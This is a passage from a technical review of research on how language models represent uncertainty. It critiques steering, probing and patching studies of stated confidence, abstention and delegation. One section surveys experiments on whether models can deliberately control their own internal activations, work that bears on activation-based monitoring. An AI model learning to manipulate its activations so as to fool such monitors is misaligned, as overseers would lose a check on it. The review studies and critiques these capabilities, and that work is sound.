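The same mechanism makes steering results harder to interpret. A steering vector with a large component in these low-impact directions can raise entropy just by making the activation longer, whatever the vector represents. Subtracting the vector lowers entropy only until it cancels the part of the activation that already points along it, and subtracting more makes the activation longer again. Researchers could test for this effect by holding the final normalisation scale fixed while steering, as Stolfo and colleagues did when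 ablating neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which change confidence without treating the options equally. These neurons move the model's output probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. If "river" is the more common word, moving towards those frequencies favours "river", and favouring one word would not produce a general change in certainty.

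### Uncertainty or a request for it

Regardless of what changes the logits, the direction in the forced-choice experiment could represent how settled the model is on one of the words, or it could represent the request to be more or less settled, which later layers then carry out like any other instruction.

A contrast between instructions can't separate the two. Let $r$ be the part of the activation that records the request and $s$ the part that reflects how settled the choice is. If the researchers subtracted the average activation under "be certain" from the average under "be uncertain", they would get

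$$v = (r_{\text{uncertain}} - r_{\text{certain}}) + (s_{\text{uncertain}} - s_{\text{certain}})$$

The request always differs between the two sets of prompts, so averaging doesn't remove its contribution. The second term might even be zero at that layer if the model acts on the request only in later layers.

Changing a model's certainty by steering, without an instruction in the prompt, doesn't show that the steered direction is the model's internal measurement of uncertainty. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues built vectors by subtracting activations on prompts without an instruction from activations on prompts with it. Adding these vectors improved how well models followed requirements for format, length and the inclusion of particular words. This doesn't make a vector for short answers the model's internal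 measurement of length. The vector may have the same effect as a request for a short answer, and the entropy direction could likewise act as a request to be more or less certain.

The effect of explicit prompts doesn't distinguish between the readings either. A clearer request should produce a stronger record of the request, but it should also help a model that can adjust its uncertainty recognise that it should do so. *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) provides slightly more telling evidence. It probed models layer by layer on five binary judgement tasks and found that instructions mainly affect how models produce their output, not how they process the input. If that holds here, "be uncertain" may change how the model turns its preference into an answer without changing the preference itself.

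A third possibility is that the direction represents how unsure the model sounds. Ji, Yu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single linear feature controls how uncertain a model sounds, and that this feature correlates only moderately with how uncertain the model is about its answer's content. Such a feature has less opportunity to affect a forced choice, because a one-word reply can't contain a hedge. Sounding unsure and choosing more evenly between the options could still go together in the model, since people who describe themselves as torn are also less predictable.

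### The dispute over activation control

Researchers have had a similar argument about whether models can control their activations. In *measuring activation control in llms*, models copied a sentence while instructed to think about something unrelated, such as bread, at a strength from 1 to 4. The commenter mentioned earlier, who worried that the activations may record bread as the requested topic, argued that they may also record the requested strength. Even "don't think about bread" would require the model to keep a record of what to avoid, perhaps along a different direction from the ordinary concept of bread. The researchers replied that using such a record to adjust activations was within the spirit of what they wanted to measure.

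Both sides have a point. A model that changes its output entropy on request does control its entropy, however it does so, because entropy is what the experiment measures. But the objection applies to what the direction represents. If the direction stores only how much uncertainty was requested, it doesn't measure the model's own uncertainty, just as a thermostat's setting doesn't measure the room's temperature.

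The results on activation control fit the idea that the model stores the request fairly well. Most of the 25 models could order the strength of a concept as instructed, and models could raise it in a particular part of the sentence, but none could concentrate it at a particular layer. A model can track its position in a sentence from the text, but the text has no information about which layer is running. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* found the basic effect in 14 models, ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Its researchers suspect the cause is a simple mechanism that marks some tokens as worth attending to, rather than metacognition.

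That study also included prompts that only mentioned the concept, such as a remark that the user often thinks about it. The difference between the positive and negative versions of these remarks was much smaller than the difference between "think about" and "don't think about". A similar control for entropy would mention certainty without requesting it, such as a remark that the user is often unsure. If the direction responded mainly to requests, that would be evidence that it doesn't only respond to words about uncertainty, but it could still represent the request rather than the model's own uncertainty.

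Stricter experiments avoid telling the model what to change. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gave models sentences with labels based on their own activations, then asked for a new sentence to match a given label. The models succeeded, and the researchers concluded that models can control some of their activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) objected that a model could do this by writing something similar to the examples, without any access to its own activations. They made four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and showed them only a score, without saying what it was based on. For sentiment at the middle layer, the measured activation drifted the same way whether the score rewarded an increase, rewarded a decrease or was random. Some settings showed significant control, but the effects were small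 and inconsistent.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of task on 42 activation measures. When Gemma-4-31B could write its own sentences, it moved its scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But other models of similar skill could move Gemma's scores about as far by writing the sentences for it, so the result didn't require access to Gemma's own activations. When the sentence was fixed, three of ten models still showed control, but they moved their scores by at most 2 points.

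### Tests that would separate the readings

A forced-choice version of the strict test would give the model a score based on its entropy without explaining the score. Half the sessions would reward high entropy and half low, with random scores as a control. The model would see only the word it chose, which reveals little about its entropy on that turn, so it would be hard to explain success as the model following a request. Failure would be weaker evidence, because a model might have an uncertainty signal that it can't adjust through feedback.

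Other tests need only ordinary forced choices. Some word pairs are more evenly matched than others, so entropy will vary even among prompts with the same instruction, or with none. Researchers could subtract the average activation on low-entropy prompts from the average on high-entropy ones, and the request would cancel out because it is the same in both groups. They would need to balance the words and their order, or the vector could reflect which words happened to be evenly matched. Similar effects from this vector and the original one on new word pairs would favour the uncertainty reading, while the request reading would become more likely if only the original worked.

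Sometimes a prompt asks for uncertainty but the logit gap doesn't change. These failures also help distinguish a direction that represents the request from one that represents how settled the choice is. Activations should shift along the first as much as they do when the instruction works, but shouldn't shift along the second. This comparison works best within one model, because activations in different models have different scales.

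Researchers could also change how settled the model's choice is without mentioning certainty. For example, they could offer a point for "lamp" in one prompt and a point for either word in another. The choice should be more settled with the first prompt. If the direction represents uncertainty, there should be a matching shift along it. If it represents the request to be more or less certain, there should be little or no shift, since neither prompt includes that request.

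Ablating the direction would also help, because if it only carries the request, removing it should leave choices made without a request as settled as before. Until someone runs tests like these, the request reading has a slight advantage because it explains every result in the abstract through instruction following, which models can certainly do.

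## Steering confidence within one task

The request for certainty cancels out of a steering vector if every example used to build it has the same prompt and only the model's confidence differs. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind built vectors this way in three 2026 studies, mostly using factual questions, which the model could get right or wrong.

### Answering or abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes an experiment in four phases. In Phase 1, the model answers 1,000 four-option questions adapted from SimpleQA. The researchers record its answer probability, rescaled to match its accuracy on 1,000 other questions, and ask it to state its confidence in a separate pass. Phase 2 repeats the questions with abstention as a fifth option. The prompt warns that some questions may have no correct answer, although every question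 has one. In Phase 3, the researchers steer the model while it responds to the Phase 2 prompt. In Phase 4, they tell it to abstain whenever its confidence is below a given threshold.

In Phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in Phase 1. The lower its answer probability had been in Phase 1, the more likely it was to abstain, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%. Gemma 3 27B tended to answer at lower probabilities than GPT-4o did, and its equivalent threshold was about 38%. Because the Phase 1 prompt didn't mention abstention, that option can't have influenced the confidence measure.

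The researchers checked whether the wording of the questions could explain this. They converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its wording and meaning, and reduced the embeddings to ten components. They measured each question's difficulty as the share of 20 runs with shuffled options in which GPT-4o was right. They also measured how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. In a regression that included all of these controls, GPT-4o's answer probability had about ten times the effect of the strongest control. Three of the embedding components still had significant effects, so wording mattered a little.

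These controls leave two gaps. The ten components captured only 23% of the variation in the embeddings, so they could have missed many features of the wording. The researchers report the wording controls for GPT-4o, but for Gemma, the model they steered, they controlled only for difficulty. In the Gemma regression, a 0.1 increase in answer probability was associated with about 43% lower odds of abstaining, but difficulty also had a significant effect.

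A linear probe provides better evidence about Gemma. It explained 58% of the variance in answer probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence at the last token before the answer in Phase 1. It explained almost none of either at the last token of the question, before the options. So Gemma's confidence seems to depend on how it compares the options, not just on whether the question looks hard.

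### A vector that includes the abstain option

To build the steering vector for Phase 3, the researchers took Phase 2 trials on which Gemma had answered correctly and computed the lead of its best option over abstention:

$$m = \max_{i\in\{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $C_i$ is the rescaled probability of option $i$. They chose 25 trials with a large lead and 25 with a small one, with the four answer numbers about equally common in each group. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. They scaled it to 3% of the activation's usual length, multiplied it by up to 2, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations on 500 other questions.

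Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, both averaged over layers 30 to 40. Because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, general disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the changes.

It is harder to rule out that steering acted directly on the token "5", which stood for abstaining. The researchers could balance the numbers 1 to 4 across the two groups, but not "5", because its probability helped define the groups. The averages below show how much the groups differed. The last column divides the remaining probability equally among the other three options.

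| Trials | Best option | Abstain | Each other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Low confidence | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The high-confidence and low-confidence groups differed mainly in how far the best option stood out, which is somewhat reassuring. The best option was eight times as likely as each of the other three in the high-confidence group and twice as likely in the low-confidence group. The abstain option was 1.5 times as likely as each of those three in the high-confidence group and 1.8 times as likely in the low-confidence group. But these ratios describe the trials used to compute the vector, and the vector could still have worked mainly by changing the logit of "5".

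Those two possibilities would affect the real options differently. Without steering, the best option had an average probability of 0.37 and the abstain option 0.25, so the best option had about 49% of the probability on real options. If steering only lowered the logit of "5", that share would stay the same, and the best option would gain about 0.05 for every 0.10 that abstention lost. If steering made Gemma more confident in its answer, the share should rise. The researchers emphasise that the best option's probability rose as abstention's fell, with a correlation of −0.89, but we would expect this in either case.

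As steering lowered the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%, accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a fixed push on "5" would tend to have the same effect. It would first change the decision on questions where the best option barely led abstention, and Gemma is more often wrong on those.

The researchers also derived the vector from the same prompt they tested it on. They used new questions, so the vector didn't depend on particular ones, but the instructions, the layout and the meaning of "5" were identical. They chose this prompt to capture confidence in the form the model uses when it can abstain. Phase 3 therefore provides no evidence about whether the vector would work with a different prompt.

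### Why the mediation result adds little

The researchers next tried to separate a change in confidence from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. Their first such quantity was the net shift in confidence,

$$M_1 = \Delta \max_i C_i - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the same question without steering. The second was the change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given probability for its best option. The first accounted for 67.1% of steering's effect on abstention and the second for 26.2%. The researchers concluded that steering mostly redistributes confidence and leaves the decision rule largely unchanged.

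The analysis can't support that conclusion, because $M_1$ comes from the same probabilities that determine whether Gemma abstains. Gemma always gave the most likely response, so it abstained exactly when $\max_i C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$ was below zero. Suppose the best option has a probability of 0.37 and abstention 0.25. To make Gemma abstain, an edit has to reduce this lead of 0.12 to below zero, so $M_1$ must be below −0.12. This is true whether the edit lowers Gemma's confidence or just makes "5" more likely.

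The percentages also aren't shares of a whole. The remaining direct effect, expressed the same way, is 39%, and the three add up to 132%. The researchers note that the parts needn't sum to the total in this kind of regression. Controlling for difficulty raised the main figure to 71%, but that doesn't address the overlap between the mediator and the outcome. A separate measure would be more informative, such as the confidence the steered model states in another reply.

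### A threshold in the prompt

Phase 4 tests the decision rule by varying a confidence threshold in the prompt from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Models were instructed to rate their confidence silently and answer only if it exceeded the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its answer probability from Phase 1 had about as large an effect on abstention as the threshold did. But GPT-4o was too cautious, since with an answer probability of 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%.

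This result is better than the one in the penalty test by Wang and colleagues, where models changed neither their stated confidence nor how often they abstained. This task is also easier, because the prompt states the threshold and the model doesn't have to work it out from a penalty.

The prompt that worked for GPT-4o failed with Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers chose the one with which it always abstained. Gemma then responded strongly to the threshold, but including its confidence improved predictions of abstention less than it had for GPT-4o. Adding Phase 1 answer probability to the threshold raised the fit, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.342 to 0.368 for Gemma and from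 0.105 to 0.241 for GPT-4o.

So paraphrased prompts produced very different behaviour in the steered model. This is compatible with a shared signal if wording affects only the cut-off and not the signal. But the prompt also affected the probabilities of the four answers. When the Phase 2 prompt added an abstain option, Gemma's most probable answer among the four stayed the same on 77.5% of the questions it answered and 66.9% of those it declined. Its confidence in Phase 1 was therefore only a rough guide to its confidence in Phase 2.

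### Confidence before the request for a rating

Kumaran and colleagues' study of stated confidence, which mainly used trivia questions, avoided much of the dependence on the prompt by steering Gemma 3 27B at the line break between its answer and the rating instructions. This changed the model's later rating, while steering at the token directly after the line break had no effect. Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 at the line break and at layers 30 to 35 at the colon that ends the prompt. This order suggests that the model stores something at the line break and retrieves it later.

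The researchers tested this in three other ways. In the patching experiment, they used 200 questions on which Gemma was confident and replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, which lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest rating. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. Restoring it at the line break brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25, while restoring it at the next token brought back essentially none.

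The ablation experiment left the answer unchanged and replaced the activation at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, but the same edit one token later had no such effect. We would expect a partial effect if the model also keeps some of the information elsewhere.

The swap experiment is the most convincing of these. The researchers copied the line-break activation from one trial into another, keeping the second trial's question and answer. They matched the trials for question and answer length. Activations from low-confidence trials lowered the ratings of confident answers, and activations from high-confidence trials raised the ratings of doubtful ones. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between trials of similar confidence, and they peaked at layer 26. If the activation held only the content of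 the first trial's answer, the swap should have disrupted the rating about equally whatever that trial's confidence.

Swaps avoid the problem of oversized steering vectors, which may affect the stronger of the two main steering settings. Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions stayed within natural variation. This holds at the weaker setting, where the steered activation had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the original, within the usual range of 0.998 to 1.000 between trials. At the stronger setting, the similarity was 0.992 to 0.994, below that range. But edits of about the same size one token later had no effect, so size alone can't explain the results.

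These experiments are further evidence against the idea that the request for a rating triggers the whole computation. The prompt begins by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, which might lead the model to do some evaluation, but it contains nothing about confidence until after the line break. An unsure tone is also an unlikely explanation, because none of the answers contained hedging.

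The activation at the line break could still encode something simpler than uncertainty, such as how familiar the subject is. The answers Gemma rated highly were probably more often about well-known subjects, and Gemma could turn familiarity into a rating once the prompt asks for one. Swapping in an activation from a trial with a familiar subject would then raise the rating, just as it would if the activation encoded confidence. Researchers could separate the two explanations by pairing trials whose subjects are equally familiar but that differ in how consistently the model gives the same answer.

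To trace how the information travels, the researchers blocked attention between certain positions. In a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the final colon from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. In the original prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break made no difference. The researchers suggest that the information can pass through the more than one hundred tokens in between. Those tokens come after the start of the rating instructions, so the model could also do some of the evaluation there. The blocking results are therefore evidence against a fresh computation at the final colon, but they don't rule out one elsewhere after the request.

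### More than token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored signal just summarises the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activation at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers take this as support for their second-order view of stated confidence.

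However, token probabilities are a crude measure of a model's confidence in a free-text answer. If a model splits its probability between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", the first token of each gets a low probability, even though both answers name the same person. Some of the extra 38% could therefore reflect the model's confidence in the meaning of its answer, which would still be a first-order signal. A harder test would compare the activations with how often the model gives an answer with the same meaning across repeated samples.

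The researchers also argue that the model evaluates its answer separately from choosing it. Steering, patching and ablation all failed to change stated confidence when applied at the colon before the answer, the position that produces the answer's first token. A probe there explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. So the model probably doesn't read the rating directly from the activation that produced the answer. But the rating prompt already contains the answer, so editing the activation at the colon can't change the answer, and the model can still assess it from its text. That assessment might use much the same evidence as the original choice.

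In the abstention study, steering the same model, Gemma, at the last token before the answer had a large effect. The two results are compatible because, in that prompt, Gemma chooses between answering and abstaining at that token. They do show that the two vectors act at different points in the computation. If stated confidence and abstention share a signal, steering with a vector for stated confidence should also change abstention, but neither study tested this.

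The pattern at the line break recurred when Kumaran and colleagues asked for ratings from 0 to 100, used maths problems and exam questions, and tested Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small. But steering was weaker in Qwen, and ablating the line break had no effect in Magistral, perhaps because its written reasoning held the same information. On the exam questions and in Magistral, swaps worked mainly by raising low ratings, possibly because most ratings were already high.

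These replications support the view that models commonly store information about an answer before they have to rate it. But each one uses new activations from its own setting, so they do not by themselves show that one vector works in all of these settings.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

In June 2026, Kumaran used a related design to test what a model's stated confidence measures. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then saw the answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or abstain. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting abstention and another for predicting correctness, then subtracted the second from the first.

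Four models that answered without written reasoning each took two sets of questions. The difference for stated confidence on the ten-step scale was positive in all eight combinations, with a median of 0.13, compared with a median of 0.02 for answer probability. In four reasoning models tested on up to four benchmarks, stated confidence again predicted abstention better in 15 of 16 combinations. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is mainly a sign of readiness to commit to an answer, not an estimate of correctness.

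Kumaran recognises that a positive difference is weak evidence for this. If a model abstains whenever its estimate of correctness is low, that estimate will predict the model's decisions better than it predicts whether the answers are correct, because the model bases its decisions on the estimate. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at about chance (median 0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither.

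That argument works only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision. Suppose a model's estimate is $x + e$, where $x$ tracks correctness and $e$ is an unrelated error with the same variance. The model reports this estimate as its rating and abstains when the estimate is below the median. If $x$ and $e$ are normally distributed, the error alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 but predicts correctness only at chance (0.5). For example, if a model overestimates its knowledge of Brazilian football, it will give high ratings on that subject and abstain less often, without being right any more often.

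The remainder sometimes predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUROC as low as 0.40. Kumaran takes this as further evidence against an estimate of correctness, but an estimate with systematic errors could produce the same result. Kumaran also accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

Ratings and decisions share something that answer probability doesn't capture, even though the model gave the rating before the later choice was introduced. We would expect this if both behaviours drew on one internal signal, but a surface cue that affects both, such as the topic of the question, could also produce it.

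Changing the stakes would help separate a model's readiness to commit to an answer from its estimate that the answer is correct. A higher penalty for errors should make the model less ready to commit without making its answer less likely to be right. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, higher penalties didn't lower stated confidence, but they didn't change the models' decisions either. The models may have ignored the penalties, so the result doesn't count against the view that stated confidence measures readiness to commit. In Kumaran's experiment, removing the warning from the abstention prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on the SimpleQA questions from 72% to 35%. The model stated its confidence before it saw that prompt, so stated confidence couldn't reflect the change. At most, it measures which answers a model is more ready to commit to, and the later prompt helps set the cut-off for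 answering.

### From the answer to the later decision

Kumaran also trained a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 4 31B to predict whether the model would later abstain. At the token after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. At the end of the question, before the options, the abstention probe scored 0.68, so most of the information appeared only after the model had processed the options and its answer. Results were similar for Gemma 3 27B.

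The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 doesn't show that the model represents its decision instead of its chance of being right. The decision depends only on the model and the text, and the later prompt mostly repeats text the model has already processed. Correctness also depends on facts the model may not know. If the model had a mediocre estimate of correctness and based its decisions on that estimate, a probe would also predict the decisions much better than it predicted correctness.

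Kumaran built one steering vector for stated confidence and another for answer probability, each by comparing activations from the 100 highest and 100 lowest trials on that measure. The activations came from the token after the answer, and Kumaran added the vectors at the end of the abstention prompt. This design improves on the steering experiment in the abstention study because the model had not yet read anything about abstaining when it produced the activations, so the vectors couldn't have picked up the letter for "abstain" from the prompt. The experiment is the best evidence in the three studies against the explanation that steering only changes how likely the model is to output that letter. However, the prompt used to build the vectors and the abstention prompt shared the questions, the options and the way they presented the earlier answer.

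Before steering, Kumaran removed the part of each vector that pointed along the other. Both remainders changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. Steering towards low confidence with the stated-confidence remainder raised abstention. Steering towards high confidence lowered it by less, probably because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of the questions without steering. The vectors were 12% as long as the activation, up to twice the largest size in the abstention study. Kumaran compared the results with an unsteered baseline, so random vectors of the same size would be a useful further control.

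Kumaran concludes that stated confidence has its own component that can change the decision. But removing the overlap between two vectors needn't remove a signal that they share. Suppose both vectors have the same length and contain the same signal $u$ plus separate noise, so that $w_1 = u + n_1$ and $w_2 = u + n_2$, with $u$ and the two noise terms at right angles to one another. If the vectors have a cosine similarity of $c$, taking out the part of $w_1$ that points along $w_2$ leaves

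$$w_1 - c\,w_2 = (1-c)\,u + n_1 - c\,n_2$$

In Gemma 4, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.48 in the layers that Kumaran steered. At a similarity of 0.4, the remainder still contains 60% of $u$, as does the remainder from $w_2$, so both could change abstention through a single signal. In Gemma 3, the similarity reached about 0.80, and Kumaran did not try to steer with the remainders because the two vectors overlapped too much.

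## Carrying one direction to new prompts, tasks and models

Kumaran's steering vectors came from activations recorded before the model had read anything about abstaining, but the questions, options and layout were the same in both prompts. If the signal is general, a vector for it should also work when the task, subject matter or kind of input changes. Several studies have tested this by reusing one vector within one model, which is stronger evidence than building a new vector by the same method for each setting. These studies built their vectors from very different contrasts, so a successful transfer supports different conclusions in each.

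### From answer probabilities to delegation

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* comes closest to testing the shared-signal account directly. The researchers looked for directions that correlate with uncertainty in the answer logits while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other datasets and to the model's stated confidence and delegation, and steering along them changed how often it delegated.

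The researchers labelled the examples by the model's own distribution over answers, which rules out some rival explanations. The directions don't come from a contrast between instructions to sound sure and unsure, or between confident and hesitant text. Delegation is also a sensible behaviour to test, because in Ackerman's Delegate Game the models' decisions were usually more closely related to baseline entropy than their stated confidence was.

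Difficulty is harder to rule out, since a direction that tracks how obscure a question is would also carry over to other factual datasets and to delegation. *No Answer Needed* trained probes on the last token of the question, before the model answered, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The signal was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested. In models that sometimes said "I don't know" without being invited to, a question's position along the probe's direction also correlated with that response. These correlations fit a sense of difficulty as well as they fit a signal of the model's own uncertainty.

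The Llama-3.3-70B study also reports that the directions acquire "abstention-related output semantics", which presumably means that they favour words about declining to answer. This is expected on the shared-signal account, because later layers have to turn uncertainty into such words. But a vector that only pushed the model towards the word for delegating would look the same until someone changed that word.

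The steering result concerns only delegation. The transfer to stated confidence is weaker evidence if it just means that the directions predict the model's ratings, because two separate signals that rise and fall together would produce the same result.

### Sufficient but not uniquely necessary

Ablating the directions had weaker and more selective effects than steering along them. The researchers conclude that the directions are enough to influence delegation but are not uniquely necessary for it. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose the model stores its uncertainty $u$ in two places, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and delegates when their average is above zero:

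$$\frac{u_1+u_2}{2} > 0$$

Normally $u_1 = u_2 = u$, and the model delegates when their average is positive. Steering that adds 2 to $u_1$ raises the average by 1, so the model also delegates on the many questions where $u$ is between −1 and 0. Ablation that replaces $u_1$ with its mean of zero leaves an average of $u/2$, which is positive on the same questions as before. Ablation therefore changes no decisions, even though the model uses $u_1$ every time it decides.

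Ablation would also have no effect if the model never used the direction. The partial effects in the Llama-3.3-70B study are evidence that the model does use it, provided that removing other directions of similar size had a smaller effect.

Researchers could tell whether a direction is redundant or unused by removing it, fitting a new one to what remains, and repeating until no direction predicts uncertainty. If delegation then stops tracking the answer logits while accuracy stays about the same, the earlier effects were probably weak because other directions carried the same signal. If delegation still tracks the logits, the model must be using information that linear directions miss.

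The study concludes that the model can reuse uncertainty-related representations across tasks, and that their effect on behaviour depends on the task. The evidence fits this conclusion better than the stronger claim that one signal drives several behaviours in the same way.

### A maths vector on trivia questions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report a much larger transfer effect. They asked three base models to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that they could solve a problem, without solving it. They built a steering vector from competition maths problems (MATH) and added it while the models rated other kinds of question. The table gives the mean stated confidence (%) at steering strengths of −0.75, 0 and 0.75.

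| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 / 18.7 / 76.2 | 6.0 / 24.2 / 76.5 | 5.6 / 21.9 / 75.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.1 / 33.8 / 86.4 | 10.8 / 41.0 / 85.0 | 12.9 / 43.2 / 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3 / 64.0 / 68.8 | 52.7 / 59.2 / 64.3 | 52.2 / 59.6 / 62.9 |

Miao and Ungar take this as evidence of a shared mechanism by which models represent and express confidence in any domain. The vector doesn't depend on mathematical notation, but in Llama and Mistral it may be overwriting the rating instead of adjusting it. Mistral's unsteered averages on the three datasets spanned 9.4 points, but only 1.4 at the highest strength. In Llama the span fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. An adjustment to the model's own assessment should preserve more of the differences between datasets. Ratings close to the end of the scale could also bunch together, but 76% is not close enough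 to explain this.

The size of the vector makes overwriting more likely. At a strength of 0.75, the added vector is three quarters as long as the average activation at that layer, whereas Kumaran and colleagues used at most 12%. Averages can't show whether the model still gave higher ratings to the questions it had rated highly without steering. Miao and Ungar also didn't compare the vector with random ones of the same length, but adding and subtracting it had opposite effects, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

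Qwen's results fit a domain-general mechanism less well, because steering worked well on maths but carried over poorly to other tasks. On those tasks, its confidence ratings moved by only 10 to 12 points across the whole range of steering strengths. Miao and Ungar note that its confidence started higher, which left less room to raise it, but this doesn't explain why subtracting the vector lowered its MMLU rating by less than 6 points, from 64.0% to 58.3%. In their other steering experiment, Qwen's ratings on the maths problems themselves ranged from 29.3% to 92.5%.

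### What went into the vector

Miao and Ungar describe two ways of building the steering vector, and the difference between them matters more than anything in the table. The one in their methods section contrasts prompts. They put each question to the model with 11 different notes attached, then took the average activation for notes that led to confidence ratings above 75% and subtracted the average for notes that led to ratings below 25%. One note begins "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" and tells the model to keep its confidence below 20 on most problems. The version that usually produced the highest ratings had no note.

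Comparing activations within a question controls for its difficulty and topic, as they say, but it can't control for the framing of the prompt, which they also claim. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, so each activation depends only on the question and the note. The question is the same in both groups, so any difference between the groups comes from the notes. The ratings only determine which notes go into which group.

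This contrast mixes any real uncertainty with the instruction to give a low number, just as a contrast between requests to be certain and uncertain mixes it with the request. It also includes the cautious tone and the difference between a long note and a short or absent one. All of these would carry over to trivia as easily as real uncertainty would.

An effect of instructions is especially plausible because of how the notes are worded. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces the instructions from SteerConf, a method that raises or lowers stated confidence by prompting alone. SteerConf's cautious prompt tells the model that it is making important decisions and should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence. Six of the 11 notes contain the same sentence, and a seventh uses SteerConf's confident version. The vector may therefore reproduce, inside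 the model, the effect of prompts already known to change its ratings.

In the results section, Miao and Ungar instead describe a contrast between the quarter of activations with the highest ratings and the quarter with the lowest. If those examples all had the same prompt, the contrast would cancel out the instruction but not the differences between easy-looking and hard-looking questions. They give this description with their main steering results but don't say which vector they used for the transfer from maths. In the appendix, they say they used the notes only to extract the steering vector, which suggests that it came from the contrast between notes.

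Another unexplained difference is that Llama's unsteered confidence on MMLU was 48.5% in the main experiment but 18.7% in the transfer experiment. Unsteered runs use no vector, so the experiments must have differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the selection of questions.

Reversing the scale would be an easy way to test whether the vector represents low confidence or only makes the model give low numbers. If 0 meant certainly right and 100 certainly wrong, a vector for low confidence should raise the rating, while a vector for low numbers should still lower it. Testing the vector on delegation, where the model gives no rating, would be even better.

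### Stated confidence without accuracy

The steering vector doesn't appear to change the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar measured how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts and trained a probe to predict that rate from the activations. In base Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with accuracy. A second probe predicted stated confidence, and the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

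Besides measuring this angle, Miao and Ungar repeatedly fitted a direction and removed it until they had ten for accuracy and ten for confidence. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance. Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%, so there was some overlap at some layers. This is good evidence that Qwen's information about accuracy is mostly separate from its information about the confidence rating it is about to give.

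Stated confidence could still track how settled an answer is while being nearly independent of accuracy, because models can settle on wrong answers. The experiment did not include a probe fitted to answer entropy, which is the comparison needed to test the shared-signal account.

Miao and Ungar then used the two directions together. For each question, they read the predicted accuracy from one probe and chose a steering strength to produce a matching rating. On the maths problems, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 35.1 points to 3.3 in Mistral and from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama. This usefully improves the ratings, but it works because the researchers supplied a link between predicted accuracy and stated confidence that the models were using poorly.

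They also report that the relation between the confidence and accuracy directions depends on the prompt. For this test they used differences of means instead of fitted probes, and studied only base Qwen. When they asked the model only for a confidence rating, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.26 at layer 21. When they asked for a solution as well, it fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging confidence in the solution.

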